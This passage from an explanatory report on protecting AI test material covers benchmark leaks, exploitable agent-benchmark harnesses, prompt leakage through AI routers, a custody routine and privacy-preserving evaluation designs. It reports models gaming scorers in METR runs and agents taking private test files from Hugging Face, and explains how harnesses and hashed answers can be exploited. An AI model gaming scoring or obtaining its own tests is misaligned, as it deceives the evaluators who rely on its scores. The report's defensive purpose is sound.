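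Four items are about 3% of the benchmark. OpenZeppelin argues that this is enough to reshape any tool's score and reorder a leaderboard. Faults in four items could reorder tools that are a few points apart, but they would barely change most scores unless the unreviewed items have similar faults. OpenZeppelin is developing its own AI security tools, so it has an interest in how people measure them. However, it explained its technical reasoning for each of the four items, and other specialists can check it because the benchmark is open.

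Leaks and faults can also hide each other, because leaked items raise a score and faulty ones lower it. Suppose the imaginary 100-item test has 20 faulty items that nobody can pass, in addition to the 20 that leaked. The model solves 24 of the 60 sound, unseen items and 19 of the leaked ones, for a score of 43%. That looks accurate, since its true rate is 40%, but 40 of the 100 items measure nothing useful. If an item is both leaked and faulty, a model that has memorized the official answer may pass where a more capable one fails. This probably explains at least some of GPT-5.2's 31 surprising successes.

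### A weak harness

In April 2026 a team at the University of California, Berkeley, reported that a program could get near-perfect scores on most of eight prominent agent benchmarks without solving any tasks, by exploiting the way each harness awarded marks. Agent benchmarks have the model carry out work on a computer, such as fixing code or using websites. *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026) gives scores of 100% on six of the eight, though elsewhere it describes one of those six as roughly 100%. The program scored about 98% on GAIA, which tests general assistance, and 73% on OSWorld, which tests desktop tasks.

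A harness like this makes every item behave as if it had leaked. In the formula, the share c is 1, q is close to 100%, and the model's real ability no longer affects the score.

Wang and colleagues, from the same team, followed this in May with BenchJack, an automated tool for finding such flaws. Across ten benchmarks, it identified 219 separate flaws. It found ways to gain marks on all ten without doing the work, with near-perfect scores on nine. The tool had to run each benchmark in the official way, and its exploits could rely only on information and actions available to a model under test, so a real model could have used them too.

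The team sorted the flaws into eight classes, only one of which concerns answers left within the model's reach. Storing the answer key elsewhere would fix that class, but not a harness that lets the model interfere with the scorer or one that gives marks for the wrong thing. An earlier review, *Establishing Best Practices in Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, found implementation flaws in more than half of the agent benchmarks it examined. In one of them, an agent could pass by doing nothing, even if the answer key were secret.

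Custodians may have reason to keep the harness secret as well. BenchJack could read each benchmark's code, but a model under test often cannot. METR's work on two older models, OpenAI's o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, offers some support for secrecy. According to Wang and colleagues, METR saw them game the scoring in more than 30% of runs. Buntz adds that the rate reached 100% on certain tasks where the model could see how the scorer worked.

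Keeping a scorer secret is a weak defence, since the agents that broke into Hugging Face did so largely to find out about a scorer they could not see. Fixing the benchmarks looks more promising. Wang and colleagues repeatedly ran BenchJack against four benchmarks whose basic design was sound, fixing the flaws it found each time. The share of tasks it could exploit fell from nearly all to under 10%, and on two of the benchmarks it fell to zero within three rounds. BenchJack also judged the repairs, however, so a different attacker might still find exploits.

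The paper also includes a checklist of 30 yes-or-no questions for designers to answer before they release a benchmark. A standard-setter could ask the custodian of a secret test to complete a similar checklist and to let an outside reviewer check the harness on harmless sample tasks, neither of which would require revealing any real test questions.

### Leaks on the way to the model

Even a sound test has to send its questions to the model, and for many models those questions pass through other companies first. Some of these companies rent out computers that run the model. Others, called routers or resellers, forward requests to whichever host is available or cheap. In November 2026 HD Moore, chief research officer at the industrial cybersecurity company Dragos, published an experiment on what happens to prompts along the way, in *Three breaches, endless leaks*. Moore (2026) reports three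 breaches at providers, stolen prompts and ignored privacy settings.

From July to November his team sent nearly two million prompts to AI services. The prompts contained unique web links and working keys to empty cloud accounts as canaries. No legitimate system had any reason to use these, so any use meant that a person or program had read the prompt. UA.News' *Study finds secret leaks in AI service chains*, which summarises a report by Ars Technica, adds that each secret went to one provider in one request. The team also sent identical requests to the same model through different resellers, to see which routes led to a secret being used.

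Attackers were stealing data from three hosting companies, and none of them knew until Dragos told them. Constantin (2026), in *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers*, dates the earliest breach to mid-July. In the largest breach, the attackers took every request Dragos sent during a few short periods in late October, which contained a couple of hundred cloud keys. They tried some of the keys within hours.

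Other leaks happened without a break-in. Cybernews' *AI routers are leaking your passwords. Here's the proof* describes resellers that could read and keep customers' prompts with ordinary logging features. UA.News reports that systems at a Chinese AI laboratory visited the secret links in more than half of the requests sent to its models between July and October. Among requests marked "no data collection" or "zero data retention", the figure was about two-thirds. Some of these requests went to American hosts that resold the laboratory's models. *Secrets entrusted to AI exploited by strangers* mentions a link that someone in China opened 24 days after Dragos sent it.

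These findings affect how far evaluators can rely on promises such as zero retention. A zero-retention setting is an instruction to the provider not to keep requests, but the provider can ignore it or pass the request to another company that ignores it. The setting also doesn't protect against an intruder who copies requests as they arrive.

OpenRouter, a large router, said its own systems had not been breached. It removed three providers and withdrew the zero-retention label from 125 endpoints (the addresses through which customers reach a model), some only as a precaution. ENTER.CO's *OpenRouter expulsa a tres proveedores de IA por filtrar prompts y claves* identifies the three providers as Together AI, Phala and Novita. But Network Security Magazine's *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* notes that neither OpenRouter nor Dragos has named them, although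 those companies have published their own disclosures.

The disclosures are useful whichever companies OpenRouter removed. In ENTER.CO's account of them, Together AI said that an AI coding agent had exposed a credential, which let an outsider download stored samples of customers' prompts. Phala reported an attack on a server that handled requests. From late May until November, Novita's misconfigured routing sent some requests to the model's original developer. An evaluator using any of these services could have lost control of its questions without making a mistake itself.

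Moore's secrets were invented, so the experiment shows only how test items could leak. It also doesn't show that every provider leaks. But in the largest breach, the attackers took all of Dragos's requests during those periods, and Dragos thinks the attackers almost certainly copied real customers' requests too. They would probably also have taken any test questions sent through the same host at the time. The evaluator probably wouldn't have found out, because someone can read a stolen question or add it to training data without triggering the kind of alarm that using a stolen key does.

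The risk is greatest for evaluators that test openly released models through routers and cheap hosts. Moore advises companies to run models on their own machines where they can, and otherwise to deal directly with a major provider. An evaluator with enough hardware can run any model whose weights are public. For a closed model, it usually has to send the questions to the developer or to a host the developer has approved.

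OpenRouter plans to keep using canaries to check where its providers send requests. Evaluators could also do this, by sending a few hundred decoy prompts through a service before trusting it with real questions. The decoys should not go to an agent with web access, which might open the links itself and set off a false alarm. Even if no alarm went off, the route might not be safe, because canaries reveal a theft only if someone uses the stolen prompts.

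## What security experts recommend

Incidents and experiments show how test material gets out, but custodians mostly have to rely on expert judgement to decide which losses are most likely and which safeguards to pay for first. The May 2026 report by Hurel and colleagues collects the views of the Secure Access to Frontier AI Taskforce, which RUSI set up to study the security risks of letting outsiders test AI models.

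The taskforce held three online workshops between October and December 2025. Participants discussed how to think about the risks of third-party evaluation in the first, matched risks to types of access in the second, and looked for ways to reduce the risks in the third. Including those consulted individually, 39 experts contributed, among them engineers, evaluators, red-teamers and policy specialists, some from AI developers. Participants and some other specialists reviewed drafts in early 2026.

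Google supported the project and develops models of the kind the report covers, so it has an interest in the level of security that evaluators must provide. The report states that its views are not necessarily Google's, and evaluators also took part in the workshops, which is some protection against a one-sided result.

The report covers only closed models, whose weights are not public, and only evaluators that are companies or independent researchers. It leaves out tests by government regulators. It therefore deals with only two of the six custodians of the imaginary pathogen test, the evaluator and the developer.

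Hurel and colleagues also distinguish deliberate attacks, accidents and misbehaviour by the model, and focus on the first two. Their report's list of threats does not include a model that tries to obtain its own test. Two months after the report's publication, OpenAI's agents took private test files from Hugging Face.

### How the matrix works

The report's main product is a matrix that rates how much each type of access to a model contributes to each security risk. The access types range from sending the model questions to changing its weights. For example, write access to the model's internals rates high for manipulation, because someone who can change the weights can plant a hidden behaviour. Sending questions has no rating for manipulation because it doesn't change the model.

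A rating is high if the access is a primary means of carrying out the attack, which would be significantly harder without it. It is medium if the access helps meaningfully but is not the main route, and low if its contribution is indirect or limited. These ratings measure how much the access helps an attacker, not how much damage the attack would do, although Hurel and colleagues call them severity levels.

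The ratings are judgements based on research, reported incidents and the consultations, and the report describes them as "merely indicative". Nobody knows how many evaluators lose test data in a year, so nobody can turn "high" into a probability. Each cell also has a single rating, which hides any disagreement among the experts. The report uses citations in the cells to indicate how strong the evidence is, and the row for evaluation data has none. The taskforce wants to correct the ratings using data from real evaluations, which would help if evaluators and developers agree to report their losses.

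### The row for evaluation data

The row covers both evaluation data and results, at access levels AL1 and AL2.

| Risk | Rating | Reason in the matrix |
|---|---|---|
| Model theft: someone obtains a working copy | Not applicable | None |
| Capability reconstruction: someone learns enough to build a similar model | Medium | The data reveal what the model can do and where development is heading |
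| Model manipulation: someone alters the model | Low | The same |
| Jailbreak or other safety bypass | Medium | Results reveal known weaknesses and defences |
| Weaponisation: someone uses the model's capabilities to cause real harm | Low | Threat models, which describe likely attackers and methods, could help attackers choose targets |
| Accidental exposure | High | Sensitive findings and methods get out |
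| Credential compromise: someone steals login details | Medium | An intruder gets into the evaluation systems |
| Access persistence: access continues after permission ends | Not applicable | None |

Hurel and colleagues conclude that evaluation data and ordinary question-and-answer access carry the lowest overall risk, but they don't explain how they combined the individual ratings. A crude check is to count low as 1, medium as 2 and high as 3, and average the available ratings. Evaluation data then score 1.8 and question-and-answer access 1.9, against 2.6 for write access to the model's internals. Configuration, meaning access to settings such as the model's standing instructions, also scores 1.8 and has no high ratings. So evaluation data are among the lowest risks, but not distinctly the lowest.

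Most of the reasoning is sound if the aim is to protect the model. Someone who steals a table of scores learns roughly how good the model is but doesn't get the model itself, as they would by stealing the weights. The high rating for accidental exposure also makes sense, because people often share results in ordinary documents and can easily send one to the wrong person. The report's example of accidental exposure is Meta's LLaMA, which the company gave to approved researchers in February 2023. The full model, including its weights, then appeared on a public file-sharing network.

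The "not applicable" for access persistence is harder to defend. The report's example of that risk is the folder of training guidance that one of Anthropic's contractors left open. Test files can be left open in the same way, and cancelling an evaluator's login does not remove copies it has already downloaded.

### Does the low rating hold?

The matrix is mainly about the developer's assets. Its columns cover ways to steal, copy, alter or misuse a model, so it can easily leave out harm that evaluation material causes without a model.

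Hazardous biology answers are the clearest example. The report defines weaponisation as applying a model's capabilities to cause real harm. Someone who reads a leaked, expert-checked answer about a pathogen doesn't need the model, so the low weaponisation rating doesn't cover this danger. If the matrix had a column for the spread of hazardous knowledge, the answers would rate high under the report's own definition, because the leaked text is what the attacker needs. The questions alone might rate medium, or lower if they reveal only what a textbook would.

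A library of working attacks fits the jailbreak column, where the row is rated medium. That seems too low for at least some attacks. If a red team needed three weeks to find a prompt that gets past a deployed model's safeguards, anyone who steals the record saves those three weeks, and a less skilled thief may gain an attack he could never have found. This meets the test for a high rating. But an attack that a tester found in ten minutes gives a determined attacker little help, and one the developer has since blocked gives even less, unless it works on other models. The rating should depend on how hard the attack was to find and whether it still works.

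The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025) sorts information from biology evaluations into three tiers: public, trusted networks and private disclosure. It puts specific model vulnerabilities and private datasets in the private tier. Only those who need the information for a decision should see it, such as the developer, the evaluator or national security bodies.

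The Forum describes itself as an industry-supported non-profit, and its members have a commercial reason to keep their models' weaknesses private. Its tiers also cover reporting rather than storage. But because they deal with the content of evaluations, they are a better guide to this question than a matrix about access to models. The taskforce's low overall rating is reasonable for scores, summaries and harmless items, but a custodian should not apply it to hazardous answers or attacks that still work.

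Hurel and colleagues expect users to reclassify risks to suit the context, and they cite training and evaluation data as an example of how subjective the ratings are.

### From controls to a custody routine

The report lists technical, procedural and contractual controls for each risk. It presents them as ways to secure access to models, and much of the research behind them concerns model weights, for which RAND has proposed security levels. Most of the controls also suit test material. The table rearranges them into a routine for any custodian and adds two steps that the report doesn't list by name, grading and encryption.

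| Step | Failure it addresses | Nearest control in the report | Responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade the material | Hazardous items get too little protection, or harmless ones too much | Access tiers based on clearance or the scope of the evaluation | Developer |
| Vet people and organisations | An insider steals material or a careless evaluator loses it | Vetting, staff screening and a security assessment before access | Joint |
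| Apply least privilege (give each person only the access the job needs) | One stolen account opens everything | Least privilege and need-to-know approval | Developer |
| Encrypt | A thief can read a stolen laptop or backup | Evaluators' policies for storing and sending transcripts | Joint |
| Isolate the work area | Someone copies a file to the wrong place | Secure handling environments that block exports | Developer |
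| Log access | Nobody can tell who opened what | Session logs, reviews and monitoring for unusual activity | Joint |
| Expire credentials | A former tester can still log in | Automatic expiry, backed by regular checks | Developer for expiry, joint for checks |
| Limit retention | Old copies pile up | Evaluators' policies for keeping transcripts | Joint |
| Destroy copies | Files outlast the project | Destruction clauses in contracts | Joint |
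| Give notice of a breach | Other holders don't know they need to act | Notification duties in contracts | Joint |

The report groups its controls into 21 sets. It assigns eight to the developer alone, including all the technical ones, and the other 13 to the developer and evaluator jointly. The evaluator is never solely responsible, even for its own policies on storing transcripts. This division suits a test in which the developer hosts the model and the evaluator logs in, but not a question set on the evaluator's own server, where only the evaluator can set the permissions and the developer may be the one who shouldn't have access.

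Another risk of joint responsibility is that each side assumes the other has checked. Anthropic and Irregular both thought Irregular's test environments had no internet access. It would be safer to make whoever holds a copy responsible for every step and give the other party the right to see proof.

Some of the controls don't exist yet, including a security standard for third-party access. Hurel and colleagues want developers, evaluators and policymakers to write this standard together. For now, an evaluator that wants to comply has to work out the details itself.

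The Frontier Model Forum's three tiers are a good starting point for grading material, though the boundaries are not sharp. The middle tier can include information about datasets with hazardous knowledge. Private datasets belong in the closed tier, but a footnote allows some sharing of those through trusted networks as well. The Forum also marks several kinds of information whose tier may depend on the results. A custodian should therefore grade material on arrival and again after testing, because a fairly mild question can produce a transcript with a dangerous answer.

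A record's security grade can also be lowered over time. The Forum suggests sharing a vulnerability more widely once the developer has patched it, or after a set time, such as 12 months. Sharing on a set date seems risky if the attack still works. Neither rule suits hazardous biological information, since patching a model does not make a laboratory method safer.

Someone also has to decide what counts as hazardous. SecureBio withholds material if it falls within a refusal set called BioTIER, or after consulting people from universities, civil society and government. It also states whether the omissions materially affect its conclusions, a useful practice for any custodian because readers can't otherwise tell whether a missing passage was a detail or the main finding.

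The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) asks outside assessors to show "security readiness" before they receive privileged access. They should have strict data-handling rules, confidentiality agreements and strong access controls. The taskforce similarly wants a mandatory security assessment for each evaluator. Neither asks developers to pass a matching check before they receive an evaluator's secret questions.

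Evaluators have had to protect their tests themselves. When SecureBio runs its private evaluations, it withholds the solutions and scoring information and reports only summary statistics, so that developers can't train a model to do well on particular tasks. It forbids training on any part of its tests and reserves the right to change or refuse an evaluation if the protections are inadequate. SecureBio says its procedures would hold even if a developer broke the contract. It is assessing its own work, but planning for a breach is sensible.

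Least privilege can conflict with good testing. The Frontier Model Forum says assessors should receive the minimum information necessary, but it also suggests giving adversarial testers a list of known vulnerabilities so they don't waste time rediscovering them. An assessor who repeats a developer's test may need the exact prompts and scoring rubrics. In both cases, useful work requires another copy of sensitive material. The custodian can limit the risk by giving each tester only the part relevant to the task and by removing harmful answers when the attack alone is enough.

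**Storage and isolation.** The taskforce asks evaluators to have policies for secure storage but doesn't mention encryption. *Insecure Storage of Red Teaming Artifacts*, by the security vendor Pillar Security, gives more specific advice for red-team records. It describes a notebook of working exploits left on a shared drive after a test, and recommends an encrypted vault, a fixed lifetime for each file, automatic clean-up, and a ticket that tracks each file until someone shreds or archives it. A small evaluator could adopt these ordinary measures within weeks.

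Encryption protects the data on a stolen disk, but it does little against someone who logs in with a valid account and reads the decrypted file. If the work area also blocks downloads and outside connections, the intruder has to photograph the screen or copy the text by hand, which is slow and may leave an unusual pattern in the logs.

**Retention and destruction.** The taskforce's table lists rules for keeping and destroying transcripts under model theft, because a competitor could use a large collection of a model's answers to train a copy. For red-team records, a better reason for such rules is that any old file could leak a working attack or a hazardous answer. Investigators may still need old records, as Anthropic did when it searched for its models' break-ins, so the most hazardous passages should be destroyed sooner than the logs, which are much less dangerous.

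**Breach notice.** The report recommends notification duties but does not say how quickly a custodian must report a loss or to whom. Its only time limit is for dangerous capabilities: an evaluator that discovers one should tell the developer within the number of hours that the contract sets. A custodian that loses test material should tell the developer, the test's author and anyone else who relies on the test's scores, because a leak can harm all of them.

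The Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* page lists briefs through July 2026 on subjects such as agent security and incident reporting, but none has a title about the custody of test material. Custodians have to assemble their rules from documents that are mostly about other subjects.

The full ten steps are for material that could hurt someone. Harmless grammar questions need little more than a short access list and a backup. Even for dangerous material, the steps mustn't use up the few days an evaluator may have with a new model, so both sides should settle the vetting, the contract and the work area beforehand. The first recommendation in Hurel and colleagues' summary is that security concerns should not get in the way of safety-critical evaluation.

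### One set of transcripts, from receipt to destruction

Suppose a developer asks a small evaluator to test its new safeguards and wants to send the evaluator 400 red-team transcripts from an earlier round. The numbers and deadlines are invented, but the steps follow the routine.

The developer and the evaluator sign an agreement before the evaluator receives any files. It names five people who may see the files, ends their access after 90 days, sets a date for destroying the files and requires notice of any breach within 24 hours. The developer checks the evaluator's security. The evaluator screens the five people and appoints one of them as custodian, so that everyone knows who is responsible for this copy.

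On day 1 the developer sends the encrypted transcripts, and sends the key by a separate route. The custodian opens the transcripts only in an isolated work area and numbers each one in a register. She also records a cryptographic hash of each file, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the contents.

The custodian and a biologist on the team then grade the 400 transcripts. The attack failed in 340 of them, which get the lowest of the three grades but stay private because they show how the safeguards respond. Another 45 contain attacks that worked but produced harmless answers, and the last 15 contain successful attacks and hazardous biology. The custodian and the biologist can open all 400, one analyst can open the 385 without hazardous biology, and the other two analysts can open only the 340 failed attacks.

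The biologist records her judgement of the 15 hazardous transcripts by day 20. The custodian then deletes the harmful answers, even though the contract allows storing them for another 70 days. The custodian keeps the attack prompts because the evaluator still needs them to test the new safeguards.

The analysts use an AI model to summarise the rest. They run it inside the work area, because pasting the transcripts into a commercial chatbot would create a copy that the evaluator doesn't control. One of the two junior analysts leaves on day 30, and her credentials expire automatically that evening.

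By day 45 the developer has blocked 40 of the 45 attacks that produced harmless answers, and the other five still work. The evaluator retries the 40 blocked attacks, confirms that they fail, and moves their transcripts to the lowest grade.

On day 60 the monitoring system reports that the senior analyst's account opened 300 transcripts between two and four in the morning. He was asleep, and someone had stolen his login. The custodian disables the account and tells the developer the same day. The work area blocked downloads, but the intruder may have photographed the screen, so she has to assume that the intruder has copies of all 300 transcripts.

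The register now saves a lot of time by showing that the 300 transcripts include four of the five attacks that still work, so the developer blocks those four first. It also shows that the account could not open the 15 transcripts graded as hazardous. If all five people had shared one folder and one password, the developer would have had to treat every attack as stolen, and the evaluator could not have said who had read what.

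The evaluator delivers its findings on day 85. On day 90 the custodian deletes the transcripts, the analysts' notes and any scripts they wrote to repeat the attacks. She also destroys the encryption keys, which makes any forgotten backup unreadable. A colleague checks the work, and both sign a record of it. The team will still remember some of the attacks, so its duty of confidentiality continues.

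The evaluator keeps its report, the register and the access logs for another year, in case a theft is discovered late. Under the agreement, the developer keeps the original transcripts for the same period. If someone disputes the findings, a reviewer can compare the developer's files with the fingerprints in the register. A mismatch would show that a file had changed since day 1.

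## Technical ways to run a test without handing it over

Custody routines limit the damage when one organisation lends sensitive material to another. Several technical designs are meant to avoid lending it at all, by allowing a model to be tested without its developer reading the test.

### The mutual-privacy problem

The obstacle is the mutual privacy problem that Bucknall and colleagues define, in which each side needs something the other wants to keep private. The developer wants to protect its weights and the evaluator its questions, but both have to trust the score.

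The definition counts assurances as information, which makes the problem harder. A developer may not want to read the questions but may still want assurance that the evaluator is staying within agreed limits. The obvious way to get this is to watch the evaluator's requests, but those requests contain the questions. The evaluator wants assurance that it is testing the same version the public will use, but a full description of that version could reveal commercial secrets. Bucknall and colleagues suggest giving each version an arbitrary identification number that reveals nothing about its design. This would be easy, but the evaluator would still have to trust the developer to give the right number.

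They argue that current methods protect evaluators poorly because most outside tests run through an API that the developer operates. Proposals for better audits often have the same weakness. One scheme let outsiders query a private model, but only after the developer had read and approved all their code. Two others used cryptographic proofs to protect the model but assumed that the developer could see the whole audit. A badly drafted legal duty to accept outside testing might create the opposite problem by leaving the model exposed.

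Some people think developers should see the tests because they know best how to get results from their own models. After an early audit by the organisation now called METR, Anthropic wrote that it could have helped the auditors find more concerning behaviour if it had known their methods. Bucknall and colleagues would rather give the evaluator more information about the model, even if the evaluator wastes time rediscovering things. That seems the better choice for a dangerous-capability test, where a low score suits the developer.

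| Design | Can the developer read the test? | Can the evaluator read the weights? | Who or what must they still trust? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promise not to log or train | Yes | No | The developer and every company that carries the prompts |
| Hashed answers | Yes, except for the answers | No | Whoever runs the test and reports the score |
| Escrow | No | No | The escrow holder |
| Trusted execution environment | No | No | The chip maker, the cloud provider and the approved software |
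| Cryptographic computation | No, if the method hides both sides' inputs | No | The mathematics, the software and sometimes separate operators |

### Promises not to log or train

The simplest arrangement is a contract in which the developer promises not to store the evaluator's questions or use them for training. Writing for Google DeepMind, Isaac, Messing and Lum say in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (2026) that contracts and zero-logging rules have long kept outside evaluators' test prompts confidential. An evaluator has no way to check whether the prompts stay confidential.

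A developer can break such a promise by accident. The prompts may pass through error reports, abuse monitoring and backups, and the promise holds only if all of these systems follow it. A downstream host can also ignore the setting, as Dragos found with its planted secrets. *Double Blind Evals* cites work by Xu and colleagues, who found strong evidence of leaked benchmark data in about half of the 31 models they tested. They studied public mathematics benchmarks, so their figure shows how easily test items get into training data, not how often developers break contracts.

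Contracts are still worth having because they cost little, work with any model and give the evaluator a legal claim if it can prove a breach. A contract may be enough for harmless questions that their makers can replace.

### Hashed answers

A second approach is to publish the questions and conceal the answers. *Hashmarks* (Bricman, 2023) borrowed the method from password storage. A website can check a password without keeping a readable copy, because it stores only a hash. The right password gives the same hash, but nobody has a practical way to recover the password from the hash.

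The test's maker publishes a salt *s*, which is some text to mix in with the answer, and the hash of the salt and the correct answer *a* together:

h = H(s + a)

A tester asks a model the question, adds the model's answer to the same salt, hashes the result and marks the answer correct if the hash matches h. Bricman uses the question as the salt, so the same answer has a different hash under each question, and an attacker can't prepare one table of hashed answers for the whole test.

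The scheme also checks the answer key. Each expert writes some questions and sends them, with hashed answers, to an auditor. The auditor passes the questions to the other experts, who answer them and hash their answers in the same way. The auditor then discards any question that too few experts answered or whose hashes don't match. This removes many mistakes without the auditor reading any answers.

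The main weakness is that an attacker can hash plausible answers one after another until one matches. This takes at most the number of plausible answers times the time per hash, divided by the number of processors. With a million plausible answers, one second per hash and 1,000 processors, the maximum is 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes.

Slower hashing would make the same attack take about 17 hours, using settings Bricman describes that need about a minute per hash on one core of an ordinary computer. An honest tester would need only 100 minutes of hashing for a 100-question test. But many questions have far fewer than a million plausible answers. A question in SecureBio's virology test has at most ten statements, which allow at most 2¹⁰, or 1,024, combinations. Even at a minute per hash, a single core could try them all in about 17 hours.

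A language model can also rank the guesses by likelihood. If the correct answer is among its first 100 suggestions, one core can find it in less than two hours. Bricman acknowledges this and argues that such a model already has some of the knowledge. It does, but a person with 100 suggestions doesn't know which one is correct until he checks them against the hash. Publishing only the total number of correct answers wouldn't solve this, because he could vary one answer at a time and see whether the total changed.

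The answers therefore have to be hard to guess and unambiguous. "Sodium chloride" and "NaCl" have different hashes, so a correct answer in the wrong form gets no marks. The method suits questions that ask for the standard name of a chemical, but not questions that ask why an experiment failed. Because the questions are public, a developer can also train its model to fail them.

### Hazardous questions and escrow

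Some tests can reveal sensitive information even when their answers are hidden. A question about what went wrong at the seventh step of a dangerous procedure may have to describe the first six. The choice of questions can also show a reader which problems experts think are worth solving.

In an online discussion, one writer of sensitive tests called this the biggest obstacle. Mixing the real questions with many harmless ones might hide which ones mattered, but the writer thought some questions would be unsafe to publish among any plausible number of decoys. The writer instead proposed escrow, in which a neutral party holds the test, the model or both, and releases only the agreed results.

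In the full version, the evaluator sends its test to the escrow holder and the developer sends a copy of its model. The holder runs the test on its own secure computers, reports the agreed results and deletes everything. Kaggle, a website for machine-learning competitions, uses a less secure version, in which competitors submit a model and receive its score on hidden data. *TRUCE* (2024) describes a similar design for language models, in which both the model and the test are unencrypted while the test runs.

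Escrow can handle tests that hashing can't, such as those with long answers that an expert has to grade, because a person at the escrow holder can read everything. It also needs no new technology. Bucknall and colleagues expect the difficulty to be political, since developers would have to give up some control over the evaluation and both sides would have to agree that the intermediary was unbiased.

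The holder would also be an attractive target, because a single break-in could yield both the test and the model, while a break-in at the evaluator or the developer would yield only one of them. The holder can show that it wiped a disk, but it can't prove that nobody made another copy. Developers seem unwilling to take the risk. *Double Blind Evals* reports no known case of an outside evaluator receiving a frontier model's unencrypted weights to protect a benchmark.

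Moving a very large model off the specialised systems it was built for is also hard. One suggested variation puts the escrow computers in the developer's own data centre, where a neutral inspector would make sure the test and the logs were deleted. The weights would stay on site, but the test questions would also be in a building the developer controls.

### Trusted execution environments

A trusted execution environment, also called a secure enclave, is an isolated part of a computer meant to do the escrow holder's job. It encrypts its memory and is designed so that even the company operating the computer cannot read what is inside. The chip can also produce an attestation, a signed statement of which software is running.

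*Double Blind Evals* describes a procedure built on PySyft, open-source software from the non-profit OpenMined. For the imaginary 100-question pathogen test, it would go roughly like this:

1. The evaluator or the developer rents a cloud computer with an enclave. The only extra power this gives the renter is the ability to switch it off.
2. As the enclave starts, it hashes each layer of its software. The chip signs the hashes with a key derived from secret numbers that the manufacturer burned into it.
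3. Each side checks the signature and compares the hashes with those of the software it has agreed to. It also includes a fresh random number in its request, so that nobody can pass off an old attestation as a new one.
4. The developer uploads its encrypted weights and the evaluator uploads its encrypted questions. Only the enclave can decrypt them.
5. Both sides approve the code that will run. The enclave runs the test, sends the results to whoever the two sides agreed should have them, and shuts down.

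Comparing hashes is useful only if people know what the software does. Ideally it is open source, and anyone can rebuild it and get the same hash. But the developer may have trade secrets in the code that runs the model, and the evaluator may want to hide how it scores the answers. The proposed solution lets each side black out parts of its code, while separate software confirms that the hidden parts call only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out of the enclave.

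*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) adds a public log. After a test, the enclave publishes a signed record that links the hashes of the model, the test and the result. A user could later ask for proof that the model answering their questions is the one that took the test. This would solve the version problem, but the developer would have to run its public service in enclaves too. The record would also show if anyone altered the answer key afterwards, though it wouldn't reveal a mistake that was there from the start.

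**Cost.** Schnabl and colleagues tested their design on Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, with 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. Their enclaves ran on ordinary processors, without the graphics processors (GPUs) that usually run AI models. Processing 100,000 tokens, or word fragments, cost $5.80 in the enclave, about 2.2 times the $2.61 it cost on the same number of unprotected processor cores and 48 times the $0.12 it cost on a GPU. (Their introduction says the enclave cost 21.7 times as much as the GPU, but by their prices that is the ratio between the unprotected cores and the GPU.) At the speeds they measured, 100,000 tokens would take about 15 hours in the enclave and eight minutes on the GPU.

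The protection also affected the scores. The enclave had so little memory that the team had to compress the model. The compressed model's accuracy on a general-knowledge test was 51.4%, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed model on the GPU.

GPUs with built-in enclaves should remove most of this overhead. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* reports speeds of up to 98% of normal on its newer chips, but NVIDIA sells the chips, and "up to" describes the best case. *Double Blind Evals* puts the overhead below 5%, but takes that figure from an earlier NVIDIA article. An independent measurement on a large model would be more convincing, though even an overhead several times higher would be tolerable for a short test.

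**What can still go wrong.** The arrangement fails if the manufacturer loses control of the secret numbers in its chips or of the keys it uses to vouch for them. Researchers have also found ways to attack enclaves, for example by inferring information from their patterns of activity. Users can reject versions with known flaws, but that doesn't protect them from flaws nobody has reported. Running the test on two manufacturers' chips would make the result more trustworthy, because a cheat would have to fool both. But as Schnabl and colleagues point out, it would also make the secrets less safe, because a flaw in either chip could leak them.

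*Double Blind Evals* speculates that enclaves could help contain advanced models during cyber tests. If a model tampered with its harness or weights, the hash would stop matching and the enclave would halt. The procedure above isn't enough for this, because it hashes the software only as it loads. NVIDIA describes attestation as typically a one-time event at startup, so an enclave would need repeated checks to catch changes a model made after that.

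An enclave protects secrets by restricting what can leave it, but many agent tests need a network of target computers or access to websites. Question-and-answer tests are therefore the easiest to run in an enclave.

### Cryptographic computation

Cryptography offers ways to compute on information that nobody reveals. In principle, these could remove the need to trust a chip maker.

In secure multi-party computation, several computers each work on a piece of the input that reveals nothing by itself. Suppose a very simple model multiplies its input by 3, and the evaluator wants to submit the number 5 secretly. The evaluator splits 5 into 12 and −7 and sends one piece to each of two computers. They return 36 and −21, which add up to 15, the correct answer. The 5 stays secret as long as the computers' operators don't share their pieces with each other. Both computers have the 3, however, and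 hiding the model's numbers as well takes further steps. A real model does billions of calculations for each word, and some of them are much harder to split than multiplication by a fixed number.

Homomorphic encryption lets a single computer calculate on encrypted data and return an encrypted result. The evaluator could encrypt its questions, and the developer could run its model on them without being able to read the questions or the answers. This requires far more computing than working on unencrypted data.

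A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer prove that a particular model produced a particular result without revealing the weights. This protects the evaluator from a developer that secretly swaps models, but it doesn't hide the test questions from the developer. Bucknall and colleagues reviewed the uses of these proofs in AI audits and found that the work had concentrated on protecting the model. They knew of no method that could prove an API operator wasn't logging what it received.

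Schnabl and colleagues describe proofs of this kind as orders of magnitude slower than their own enclave, which was about a hundred times slower than a GPU. Cryptographic computation is therefore still too slow for a test of a large language model that has to finish within days. It may be useful sooner for smaller tasks, such as proving that two tests used the same model.

### Canaries

A canary string helps the custodian find out that a copy has leaked, but it doesn't hide anything. If a model can complete the string from its first half, the model almost certainly trained on a document that contained it, since it couldn't guess 20 random characters.

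Developers can also search for the canary string and remove the files that contain it before training. This prevents accidental contamination when the developer cooperates and the string is still attached. If someone has pasted the questions elsewhere without the string, the search will miss them, and a model trained on that copy would learn the answers but not the string. A model's failure to reproduce the string is therefore weak evidence that the test was not in its training data.

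Small differences in wording can survive this kind of copying. If a custodian writes two harmless versions of each of three questions, they can be combined in 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 ways, one for each copy of the pathogen test. If all three questions leaked, the wording would show which copy they came from. In practice the custodian should vary many more questions, because a leak may include only a few. The versions also have to be equally difficult, or the scores won't be comparable.

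None of these methods would detect a thief who reads the test and tells nobody. Even a canary that works perfectly reveals a leak only after it has happened.

### From prototypes to frontier models

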